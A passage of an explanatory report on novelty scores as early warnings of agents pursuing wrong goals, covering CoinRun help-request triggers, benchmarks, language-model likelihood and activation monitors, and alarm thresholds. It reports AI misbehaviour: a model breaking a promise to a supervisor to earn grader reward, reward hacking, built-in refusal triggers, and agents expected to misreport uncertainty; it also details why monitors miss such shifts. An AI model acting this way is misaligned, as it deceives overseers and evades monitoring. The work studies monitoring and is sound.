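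The overall rate of requests gave no warning either. With the threshold at the p-th percentile of the training scores, the agent asked on very nearly p% of test steps. A designer who set the trigger to go off on 5% of familiar steps would have seen a rate of about 5% in the changed levels too.

### Distance from familiar frames

Trinh and colleagues then tried triggers that look for unfamiliar observations, using a detector called Deep SVDD. It trains a network φ to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a centre c, and scores a new input x by its distance from that centre:

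s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

A high score indicates novelty. The detector is fast enough to run at every step, but its score is a distance and doesn't correspond to a probability density.

One version of the detector received the raw image, and the other received the agent's features from the policy network's last layer before the logits. Both trained on observations from the agent's runs on ordinary levels. When the methods asked for help the same percentage of the time, the feature version clearly beat the uncertainty triggers, while the image version beat them only slightly. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the image version did less well because the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. Small objects have little effect on an image's likelihood for the same reason.

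The feature version's result is less impressive when compared with that of a random trigger, which makes requests with the same fixed probability at every step, whatever is on the screen. The random trigger significantly outperformed all five uncertainty triggers and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Like the random trigger, the feature version spread its requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

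Spreading requests out helps because some then fall near the coin by chance. If the character spends 20 steps near the coin, a trigger that fires at random on 10% of steps gives the expert two of those steps on average, and an 88% chance of at least one. A trigger that fires only at the wall gives the expert none. Deep SVDD's advantage over the uncertainty triggers therefore probably came from spreading out its requests, and is not evidence that it detected the misplaced coin.

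### Reference policies trained on the test levels

To test whether any trigger could do much better than random asking, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies, called skylines, directly on the test levels. At each step, a skyline chooses whether the agent or the expert acts, and it learns from the reward which choices work. A designer couldn't use one as a safeguard, because training it requires access to the deployment conditions in advance. Duo-AI's software documentation page *Skyline* explains that human judgement would be a poor substitute for a skyline because people and AI agents find different situations difficult, so a person can't easily tell when an agent needs help.

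One skyline received the screen image and the other the agent's features. Both did far better than every trigger, including the random one, and better than the expert playing alone. But they triggered help requests in very different situations.

| Skyline's input | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

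The image-based skyline consistently requested help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The pixels therefore contain enough information for a timely alarm, and a few steps of help near the coin are enough. But the skyline learned from reward that the coin mattered. A novelty detector has to pick out the coin from everything else that varies between levels without a reward signal.

The feature-based skyline's requests for help did not depend on where the coin was. They tended to come near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the levels had the coin on a ledge, and an agent without help could jump over it. The expert therefore collected many coins when it took control at ledges, even though the skyline had not detected them. Because a trigger can earn a high reward on this test without detecting the shift, the reward has to be read together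 with the timing of the requests.

### Features that leave out the coin

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If they are right, no monitor that relies on those features can detect a misplaced coin, whether the monitor fits a density to them or measures a distance. The five uncertainty triggers have the same limit because they use logits, which the network computes from these features. Of the detectors in the study, only Deep SVDD on raw images could then have responded to the coin itself.

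The researchers attribute the omission to PPO, which they think fails to capture things that are not immediately relevant to the reward. The coin may have been redundant rather than irrelevant. Touching it was the only way to earn reward in training, but it was always next to the end wall, so an agent that could recognise the end of the level gained nothing by also recognising the coin. This explanation fits Koch and colleagues' finding that the coin made no discernible difference to their critic's estimates.

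This is a serious problem for monitoring an agent through its own features. The redundancy that lets an agent learn the wrong goal also makes its network less likely to keep the feature that a monitor needs, so the monitor would be most likely to fail in the situations it was built for.

The evidence that the features omit the coin is indirect, though. The feature-based skyline might not have used information about the coin because ledges offered an easier rule. It asked at different rates with and without the coin, but the terrain around the coin could explain that. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen. Earlier layers, which are closer to the pixels, might retain information about the coin even if the last layer doesn't.

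Trinh and colleagues go further and argue that a good strategy for asking for help must be tailored to the agent's training algorithm. One algorithm and one game are limited evidence for that claim. A monitor with an encoder trained separately from the agent wouldn't depend on which features the agent's training preserved.

### Handing over for the rest of the level

Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a different handover in *Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert*. The paper does not appear to be public, but Plaut's 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, summarises its CoinRun results and lists it as under submission and available on request. Plaut is a co-author of both studies.

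In the new version, once the agent asks, the expert keeps control until the end of the level. The study also adds a random baseline, called "Random", which determines at the start of each level whether the agent asks. The 2024 study's random baseline, which asks with a fixed probability at every step, is now called "Heuristic". The table matches up the two studies.

| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
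| How long the expert acts | One step per request | The rest of the level |
| Asking at random at every step | Beat the uncertainty triggers, about equal to Deep SVDD | One of the two best methods |
| Asking at random at the start of a level | Not reported | The baseline |
| Highest action probability | Worse than asking at random at every step | One of the two best methods |
| Deep SVDD | About equal to asking at random at every step | Did not beat the baseline |
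| Ensemble | Not reported | Did not beat the baseline |

Deep SVDD did not beat asking at random in either study. The 2026 result is more damaging, because a method that can't beat the new baseline is no better than choosing levels at random. Plaut hypothesizes that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually design detectors to catch.

Ensembles probably fail for a different reason. They typically raise an alarm when separately trained networks disagree. If every network trained on levels with the coin at the end wall, they may all have learned to run right, so they would agree even as the agent passed the coin.

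The studies seem to disagree about the highest action probability, but the change in how long the expert keeps control could plausibly explain this. Suppose the agent still becomes unsure mostly at the wall, with the coin far behind it. If help lasts one step, the expert moves the character left and the agent moves it right again, so the character gets no closer to the coin unless the expert acts on more than about half the steps. If help lasts for the rest of the level, a single request at the wall lets the expert go back and get the coin. That change doesn't explain why the highest logit, which did about as well as the highest probability in 2024, is not also among the best methods in 2026.

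### Why a clock works in CoinRun

Asking at random at every step works as an elapsed-time trigger when the expert keeps control. If the agent asks with probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t

With q = 0.5%, the agent asks for help in 22% of the levels it would finish in 50 steps and in 99% of those that would run to the 1,000-step limit. Levels run long when the agent has missed the coin and is stuck at the wall, so most of the help comes in levels where the agent has already failed. Plaut compares this to asking for help after working on a task for a while without solving it.

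Plaut's chart suggests a lot of room for improvement. Its scale for the average return runs from 8.2 to 9.6. If the coin is again worth 10, even the agent without help gets it in roughly four levels out of five, presumably often by running into it, so only about one level in five needs the expert.

Suppose the scale runs from the agent's return alone to the expert's return alone. Handing a random 18% of levels to the expert then raises the average return from 8.2 to 8.45. A perfect trigger would hand over only the 18% that the agent was going to fail. If the expert succeeds in 96% of those, the average return is 9.93, which is higher than the expert's own. The skylines in the 2024 study may also have beaten the expert by leaving the agent in charge where it was already doing well.

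Plaut points out that the elapsed-time trigger works only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun, and suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. If the agent reaches a deadly wall after 100 steps, then with q = 0.5% it will have asked by then in only 39% of levels. Raising that to 95% requires a q of about 3%, but the agent would then also ask in 78% of the levels that it could have finished in 50 steps. A trigger based on action probability would do no better if the agent becomes unsure only once it reaches the wall.

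An estimate of the agent's progress on its task is similar to the clock but more refined. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) proposes using this estimate as a novelty signal for vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. The method reads the estimate from the policy's internal representation and needs no examples of novel situations. The paper criticises density-based detectors for memorising the distribution of training tasks.

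However, if an agent has the wrong goal, this estimate could measure progress towards that goal instead. In CoinRun, Koch and colleagues' critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall whether or not there was a coin, so an agent standing there might appear to have nearly finished. A clock has the advantage of not depending on anything the agent has learned.

### Nineteen other environments

CoinRun is only one game, and Deep SVDD might do better elsewhere. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help, in 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its benchmark is called YRC-Bench, after "yield and request control", and *YRC-Bench* (Danesh et al., 2025) presents the final version.

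Unlike the CoinRun studies, the benchmark subtracts a penalty of αR̄ from the reward for each step on which the expert acts, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, leaving every step to the expert gives a net reward of about zero. The score combines the results for several values of α.

A designer who can't see the deployment conditions also needs a way to choose the threshold. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulating deployment on the training tasks. They train a deliberately weak agent, use the actual agent as its expert, and keep the threshold that works best for this pair. Methods that used this simulation performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

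No method was best in more than 3 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Triggers based on the agent's logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments. The researchers also trained reference policies on the test tasks, as in the CoinRun study, and found that ordinary methods often fell well short of them. In a task where the robot arm packs pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest reference policy scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73.

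To find the cause of this shortfall, the researchers replaced one part of the procedure at a time. Choosing the threshold on the real test tasks instead of in the rehearsal made little difference in most environments, with CoinRun an exception. Replacing the trigger with a policy trained on the test tasks improved results substantially in 10 environments. They concluded that comparing a single score with a threshold is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask.

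The benchmark also supports the suspicion about the agent's features. In 15 of the 19 environments, reference policies given the raw observation did better than those given only the agent's internal representations or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid mazes, where the observations are simple enough that the agent's features contain most of what matters.

Although the benchmark includes CoinRun, these results provide limited evidence about agents that pursue the wrong goal. In all 11 video games, the agent trains on easy levels and is tested on hard ones. The main change in CoinRun is therefore harder, more complex terrain, and the paper doesn't describe the coin as moving from its usual place. An agent struggling with harder levels may well be unsure what to do, unlike the CoinRun agent that skilfully ran past the coin, and that uncertainty favours triggers based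 on the agent's logits.

The comparison may also be unfair to Deep SVDD. Danesh and colleagues left it at a software library's default settings. More worryingly, in their appendix the detector triggers a request for help when the anomaly score is below the threshold, but in the main text it does so when an input is far from the centre. This may only be a mistake in the description. But if the code also followed the appendix, the detector triggered requests for help in the most familiar situations, and its poor results are weak evidence about novelty detection.

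### The missing test of a density model

None of the detectors in these experiments estimates a density. Deep SVDD measures a distance, and the other triggers measure the agent's uncertainty, disagreement between networks or elapsed time. Searches found no test of a flow, autoencoder or diffusion model as a detector on a wrong-goal benchmark, although one may exist.

The closest experiments are those of Mittag and colleagues, who tested density estimates and autoencoders on agents with faulty sensors or altered physics. An autoencoder compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it, and the detector's score is the rebuilding error:

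‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Here f is the network that compresses the input and g is the one that rebuilds it. In one of their tests with altered dynamics, an autoencoder given single states had an AUROC of 0.812, between the scores of kernel density estimation and a single Gaussian on the same fault. These results don't transfer easily to a misplaced coin. As Mittag and colleagues warn, an expressive autoencoder can sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs accurately. It might well do so for a coin in the middle of a level, because it has been trained to rebuild many coins.

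The CoinRun results apply only partly to density models. The argument about features that leave out the coin applies to any density computed on those features, but the result for raw images is less certain to carry over. Deep SVDD's network only has to place familiar frames near the centre, so it can discard the coin, whereas a flow or autoregressive model fitted to the pixels has to account for every pixel value, including the coin's. To test whether this difference matters, someone could repeat Trinh and colleagues' experiment with the negative log-density of such a model in place of Deep SVDD's distance, keeping the agent, the levels and the random baseline the same.

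## Can density scores watch a language-model agent?

The CoinRun experiments lacked a density model, but a language-model agent already contains one. Such an agent carries out tasks by writing text, including commands to other software, and reading the results. Like the autoregressive image models, it predicts each item from the ones before it, but the items are tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of pixels. The log-probability of a text x with T tokens is the sum

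log p(x) = Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Because tokens are discrete, this is a true log-probability. Anyone who can run the model can therefore compute in one pass Bishop's novelty score for a user's request, a web page or an error message.

### Topic and style more than meaning

The house-number failure also occurs with plain text likelihood. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on newsgroup posts, then used it to score sentences from film reviews. The review sentences nearly always got a higher likelihood than the posts (AUROC 0.008), mainly because they were shorter. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so at 3 nats per token a 300-token post has a log-likelihood of −900 and a 20-token sentence has one of −60.

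Dividing log p(x) by the number of tokens, T, removes this effect. The usual form is the perplexity, exp(−log p(x)/T), and a high perplexity indicates novelty. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) tested perplexity with GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The paper separated background shifts, which change the topic or style, from semantic shifts, which change the features that determine the right label. The table compares the AUROC of perplexity with that of a classifier's confidence in its chosen label.

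| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Type of shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Encyclopedia entries in 4 categories | Entries in 10 other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| News in 5 categories | News in 36 other categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
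| Long film reviews | Reviews minimally edited to reverse the verdict | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |

Perplexity depends on every word, and most words carry topic and style. Suppose three changed words reverse the verdict of a 200-token review, and each adds 3 nats of surprisal. The average then rises by 0.045 nats per token. If ordinary reviews vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats per token, the AUROC is about 0.54. These inputs are guesses, but the result is close to the measured 0.535. The same arithmetic applies to a misplaced coin on a busy screen.

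Repetition also makes text look familiar, as smoothness does for images. When Arora and colleagues used test items with the phrase "and true is true" added five times, the AUROC fell to 0.196. It was 0.045 for sentence pairs in which the second sentence largely repeats the first but contains a word with the opposite meaning. Agent logs can contain the same command or error message many times, so an agent stuck in a loop could look more normal with each repetition.

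### Comparing with the base model

Developers usually pretrain a base model on a huge collection of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data. The two models supply a likelihood ratio without any extra training:

S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x)

A high score indicates novelty, because the text is plausible in general but not as an example of the fine-tuning data. The effect of text length mostly cancels, because both models assign a probability to every token. The table gives the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues measured with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

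| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Plain likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a digital assistant (SNIPS) | Two kinds of request left out of training | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests in 150 categories (CLINC150) | Requests outside those categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
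| Ordinary text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The CLINC150 result is the most relevant to an agent, because the unfamiliar requests resemble the familiar ones in style. An AUROC of 0.917 is good, but at a threshold that classified 95% of one kind of request correctly, the detector still misclassified 38% of the other kind. Subtraction made spam detection worse because spam often contains deliberate misspellings. Both models assign low probability to these, so subtracting one score from the other cancels useful evidence, as complexity corrections can.

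The ratio can fail badly on questions. With a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to solve maths problems, it scored 0.130 at telling general-knowledge questions from maths problems. Zhang and colleagues point out that questions are often short and uninformative, but that would explain a score near 0.5 better than a reversed one. Another possible reason is that developers often fine-tune such models only to predict the answers, so training changes the probabilities of the questions only as a side effect.

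Scoring the model's own answer instead raised the AUROC to 0.614, and scoring the answer given the question raised it to 0.751. But for a model fine-tuned on legal text and tested on everyday practical questions, scoring the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.992, while scoring the answer given the question gave 0.0045. A designer without novel examples to test on could easily pick the wrong scoring method.

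The maths model also shows why an answer can be a poor warning. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it worked out what share of the states have them, converted this back into a number of states, and answered "30". It seems to treat every question as a maths problem. Its output resembles its training data, which may be one reason the answer-based score was so modest.

Reinforcement learning makes an agent's rewarded outputs more probable, but it doesn't normally fit the model to the prompts. The ratio between the probabilities assigned by the trained agent and its base model is therefore not a density ratio for situations. A designer would instead have to fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on the text of the training tasks and use that copy as the monitor.

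### Densities on activations

A monitor can also fit a density to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a prompt. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to pick out the hard questions with names from Bob's group.

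The simplest detectors measured the Mahalanobis distance from the familiar activations, and others used a normalizing flow or a ratio between two Gaussians. The best result came from quantum entropy, which combines the Mahalanobis distance with distance along the directions where the new data vary unusually much. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral 7B and 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Gaussian ratio scored 0.828 for Mistral. All three figures come from detectors that also had access to the unlabelled test data, which a newly deployed monitor would not have. Detectors without that access did modestly worse on average.

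No detector worked across all models and tasks. For Llama, every average on non-arithmetic tasks was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. In an easier version of the test, part of the success came from the names used. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the single names Alice and Bob with 16 names of each kind, a Mahalanobis detector did the same or worse on all but one task.

The Gaussian ratio scored 0.846 on questions where the correct and faulty rules give the same answer, slightly higher than the 0.800 it scored where the answers differ. This is encouraging for early warning, because such a monitor might detect that a model has switched to the faulty rule before the switch does any damage, although it may only be detecting the name.

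However, an agent with a wrong goal may never switch rules. The CoinRun agent, for example, kept running to the right. If the same internal computation produces the agent's behaviour in training and in deployment, a density fitted to training activations will detect nothing unusual. Johnston and colleagues had also trained their models to tell Alice from Bob, so the activations had to represent the difference, whereas the CoinRun agent's training did not require it to represent the coin.

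### Familiar from which training?

In CoinRun, the training data are one set of levels, but a language model goes through pretraining and then post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). Plaut describes this as a central difficulty for studying goal misgeneralization in language models, because pretraining data are massive and typically not public, and a situation that is new relative to post-training may be familiar from pretraining. He knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in these models.

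The secrecy of the pretraining data is partly avoidable, because the base model is an estimate of the pretraining distribution and can score text without anyone seeing the data. The breadth of the data is a harder problem. Suppose developers train an agent by reinforcement learning to fix bugs in a test environment, and a customer connects it to a live payment system. The base model was probably trained on many manuals and discussions about payment systems, so it scores the text as ordinary, even though the agent was never rewarded or penalised for anything it did with real money.

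Situations like this deserve particular attention because pretraining may have given the agent the knowledge to act competently in them, while post-training never tested which goal it would pursue. Text that is new even to pretraining seems more likely to cause a capability failure. A base-to-tuned ratio, with the tuned model fitted to post-training tasks, could help identify these situations, since it is high when text is common in general but absent from those tasks. But most legitimate uses of a general-purpose agent also go beyond its post-training tasks, so the ratio might raise constant false alarms.

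Plaut suggests using uncertainty as a proxy for the shift when nobody can measure it directly. In tests of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions, he and his collaborators found that the probability of the top answer helped predict whether it was correct, especially in more capable models. That probability can help catch mistakes, but an agent can be certain about how to pursue the wrong goal. Plaut also expects that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He proposes his approach for alignment training, not for catching misaligned agents after deployment. A score from a separate density model at least doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

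### Are the triggers improbable text?

The paper *Goal Misgeneralization* includes a small example with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The prompt contained ten dialogues in which the model asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns, then evaluated an expression such as j + o − 6. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question and then calculate.

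"6 + 2" is very ordinary text. Suppose a monitor's model assigns 4.7 bits to each letter, 3.3 bits to each digit and none to the signs. Then j + o − 6 scores 12.7 bits and 6 + 2 scores 6.6. The monitor should also count the absence of unknowns as novel. After ten examples with two unknowns, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one has a different number. If a third of that chance goes to expressions with no unknowns, 6 + 2 gets another 5.2 bits. Its total is 11.8 bits, still less than the 12.8 bits that another example with two unknowns would get by the same rule. An expression with three unknowns would get a much higher novelty score, although Gopher handled those correctly.

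Sometimes the text stays the same when the situation changes. The same paper describes a hypothetical assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants whenever Alice wanted to see a friend. Its intended goal was to arrange meetings where she prefers. During the pandemic, Alice sends the same request, word for word, but would now prefer a video call. A monitor can detect this change only if its input includes the news or the date.

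A date or label alone can change a model's behaviour. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on an equal mixture of two policies for science questions labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". One policy answered A questions and refused B questions, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered it on B from 40% to zero. Both sets contained the same questions, so the model still had the ability to answer those labelled B, but the training had selected the policy that refuses them.

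How novel the B label is depends entirely on which data the monitor's model is trained on. A perfect model of the reinforcement-learning prompts gives B a probability of zero, so B always sets off the alarm. In the fine-tuning data, A and B were equally common. If the model is trained on all 1,500 fine-tuning transcripts and 480 reinforcement-learning prompts, B makes up 38% of the labels, and its surprisal is only 0.7 bits higher than A's. Ordinary variation in the wording of the questions would hide that difference.

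In another version the labels were years. After training on questions from 2025 and then 2026, the model still refused every question labelled 2027. A monitor that treats a new year as novel would catch this, but it would also flag every prompt from 1 January onward. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in the refusals and describe the set-up as artificial, so the result shows that such triggers can exist but not that they are common.

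*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a large commercial training run. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the process that scores its outputs. While the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other said the reverse.

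Both copies then faced the same coding task. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but they needed that tool to finish. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

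The task text was the same for both copies, so a separate density model that scores this text gives both the same score, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Scoring the model's written reasoning could work better, since the late version often stated its choice there. But on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. If such reasoning is also common in the transcripts used to fit the density model, the monitor will score it as normal. A monitor that searches for reasoning about graders would avoid this problem, but its designer would need to know what to look for.

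Some triggers should be easier to detect. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number. A density fitted to ordinary requests might well flag that block. The researchers chose this transcript as a striking example, so we can't infer from it how often a trigger is visible in the prompt.

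### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The best evidence that novelty scores can improve a language model's behaviour comes from research on its answers to questions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) studies best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a second network, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. As N grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be an odd one that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking.

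Their remedy subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity. A small predictor network P learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features T on typical answers. The adjusted score for an answer y to a question x is

r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where r is the original reward score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction error is not a density, but it serves the same purpose, since the predictor should do worse on answers unlike those it trained on. The researchers trained it only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the share of correct answers at N = 512, with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters writing the answers.

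| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The gain on school maths is substantial, although a designer could have got much of it by generating fewer answers. The reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with a smaller N, while the version with the penalty reached 82.6%. The choice of features also mattered, as the best result at N = 512 with features from a random network was 74.9%. Predictors that matched the reward model's features more closely were slightly worse at choosing answers, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

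The penalty may partly favor answers in a familiar format. In one example, it moved a long, wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000. That answer lacked the required marker before the final number. In another example, it moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Favoring a familiar format could also help explain why the penalty alone did best on BigBench-Hard, where the questions were unlike anything the predictor had trained on.

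Choosing among answers is easier than warning about a situation. Suppose the novelty score is a(x) + b(x, y), where a(x) depends on the question alone and b(x, y) on the answer. All N answers share the same question, so a(x) cancels when we rank them. To warn, we must compare scores across questions, where a(x) varies. If a bad answer always adds 5 to the score and a(x) has a standard deviation of 10, ranking answers to the same question identifies the bad one every time, but the AUROC across questions is only 0.64. Ranking also needs no alarm threshold, and a mistake means choosing a worse answer.

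The penalty also relies on typical answers being good, but a wrong goal can make them bad. If Gopher had written 512 replies to "6 + 2" and nearly all had asked what 6 is, an unfamiliarity penalty learned from the earlier dialogues would have been larger for the rare reply "8" than for another question.

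## What would make a novelty score a usable warning?

An alarm needs a threshold, unlike a ranking of answers to one question, and the more steps an agent takes, the more likely a false alarm becomes. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and the detector has a false alarm rate of 1% per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing an ordinary task without a false alarm is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Limiting false alarms to 5% of tasks requires a rate of about 0.005% per step. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes the same point about detectors that check a language model's output for made-up statements, one token at a time. For its answers of about 120 tokens, a false alarm rate of 1% per answer requires a rate of about 0.01% per token.

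Even a false alarm rate of 5% of tasks is high if the wrong goal rarely matters. Suppose one task in 1,000 exposes a wrong goal and the detector catches 80% of those. Out of 100,000 tasks, it catches 80 of the 100 that expose a wrong goal and raises false alarms on 4,995 others, so about 1.6% of alarms are real. A supervisor who has to check more than 60 alarms to find a real one will probably stop taking them seriously. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% of tasks, or about one false alarm in 1.25 million steps. With a threshold that strict, the detector would also catch fewer of the real cases.

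The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often tasks expose the wrong goal. If one task in 20 did, 46% of the alarms would be real. The same detector is therefore more useful just after a big change in the agent's surroundings, when such tasks are more common, than in a long, stable deployment.

### Thresholds for whole tasks

Steps are rarely independent, which reduces the number of tasks with false alarms. If false alarms come in runs of 50 steps, a rate of 1% per step gives an average of one run per five tasks, and about 18% of tasks have at least one run.

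Calibrating on whole tasks spares a designer from guessing at the correlation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score from each of a robot's calibration runs and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of these maxima. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses an example's rank among held-out examples to guarantee an error rate. With 99 ordinary tasks, a designer could set the threshold at the fifth-highest maximum. A new ordinary task is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, however correlated its steps are. Whole-task calibration also needs less data. A 5% rate per task requires at least 19 ordinary tasks, while a p-value of 0.005% for a single step requires about 20,000 held-out steps.

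The guarantee assumes that the new task and the calibration tasks are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The guarantee doesn't limit misses, because a task that exposes a wrong goal comes from a different distribution and the calibration set contains no examples of it. If the novelty score were replaced with a random number drawn at the start of each task, the false alarm rate would still be 5%, as guaranteed, but the detector would catch only 5% of the tasks that expose a wrong goal.

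An alarm doesn't prove that the input is novel. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives two other explanations: the input may be a rare example from the training distribution, or the training examples may not have been independent and identically distributed.

### Adding up evidence

A weak sign that lasts for many steps can still add up to strong evidence. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

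S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log [p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)])

Here p₀ is the density of familiar inputs, p₁ is the density of novel ones, and the alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold h. The sum never falls below zero, so a long run of familiar inputs can't cancel out later evidence. A designer who doesn't know p₁ can instead add the novelty score minus a reference value set slightly above the score's average on familiar inputs.

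*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the trade-off in choosing h. The average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only linearly. No method can do much better. If false alarms are to occur once in γ steps on average, the delay is at least about

ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the novel inputs from the familiar ones, or the average evidence per step in nats. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a similar bound for tasks of fixed length, in which the evidence required grows with the logarithm of the length.

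For the misplaced coin, the first bound requires 9.9 nats of evidence to keep false alarms to 5% of 1,000-step tasks, or about one in 20,000 steps. If the coin raises a normally distributed score by δ standard deviations, each independent frame supplies δ²/2 nats.

| Rise in the score (standard deviations) | Evidence per frame | Frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (earlier estimate for the whole frame) | 0.0018 nats | about 5,500 |
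| 0.5 | 0.125 nats | 79 |
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 20 |
| 2 | 2 nats | 5 |

If the character spends 20 steps near the coin, the score has to rise by at least one standard deviation per frame to give a usable warning. A score for the whole frame would need frames from more than five full levels. Correlation between frames would usually make the wait longer.

Real detectors do worse than the bound. Itkin's 33 features per token supply about 3.5 nats, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the shortest possible delay is about 1.3 tokens. The best detector caught fewer than a third of the made-up passages and took 11 to 13 tokens on those it caught. When Itkin included the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. A simple linear detector took 31 tokens on the passages it caught. Most of the best detector's improvement over the linear one came from a better score for each token, and only about a quarter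 came from adding up evidence over time.

CUSUM also did badly on the lunar lander, where Mittag and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.495 across the nine faults. It wasn't the best detector even for gradual drift, which should suit it. One plausible reason is that its score also tended to rise during clean flights.

Another method, the conformal martingale, keeps a running total of the evidence for novelty, like a gambler's money in a fair game. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software for this method. The total starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 on familiar data. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the stream.

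With the factor 1/(2√p), for example, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and three in a row take it from 1 to 125. But 100 steps of familiar data typically shrink the total to a few billionths, so a later change would take much longer to detect. The software therefore includes a version that keeps restarting.

A test that ranks each input against all earlier ones, including novel ones, becomes less sensitive as novel inputs accumulate. After 1,000 familiar inputs and 1,000 novel ones that all score higher, a formula in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives the next novel input an average p-value of about 25%. A fixed calibration set avoids this problem.

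The guarantee for martingales again assumes exchangeable inputs, but consecutive frames are not exchangeable. A designer could use one p-value per task instead, but the alarm might then come only after the agent had pursued the wrong goal in several tasks.

### Warning before an irreversible act

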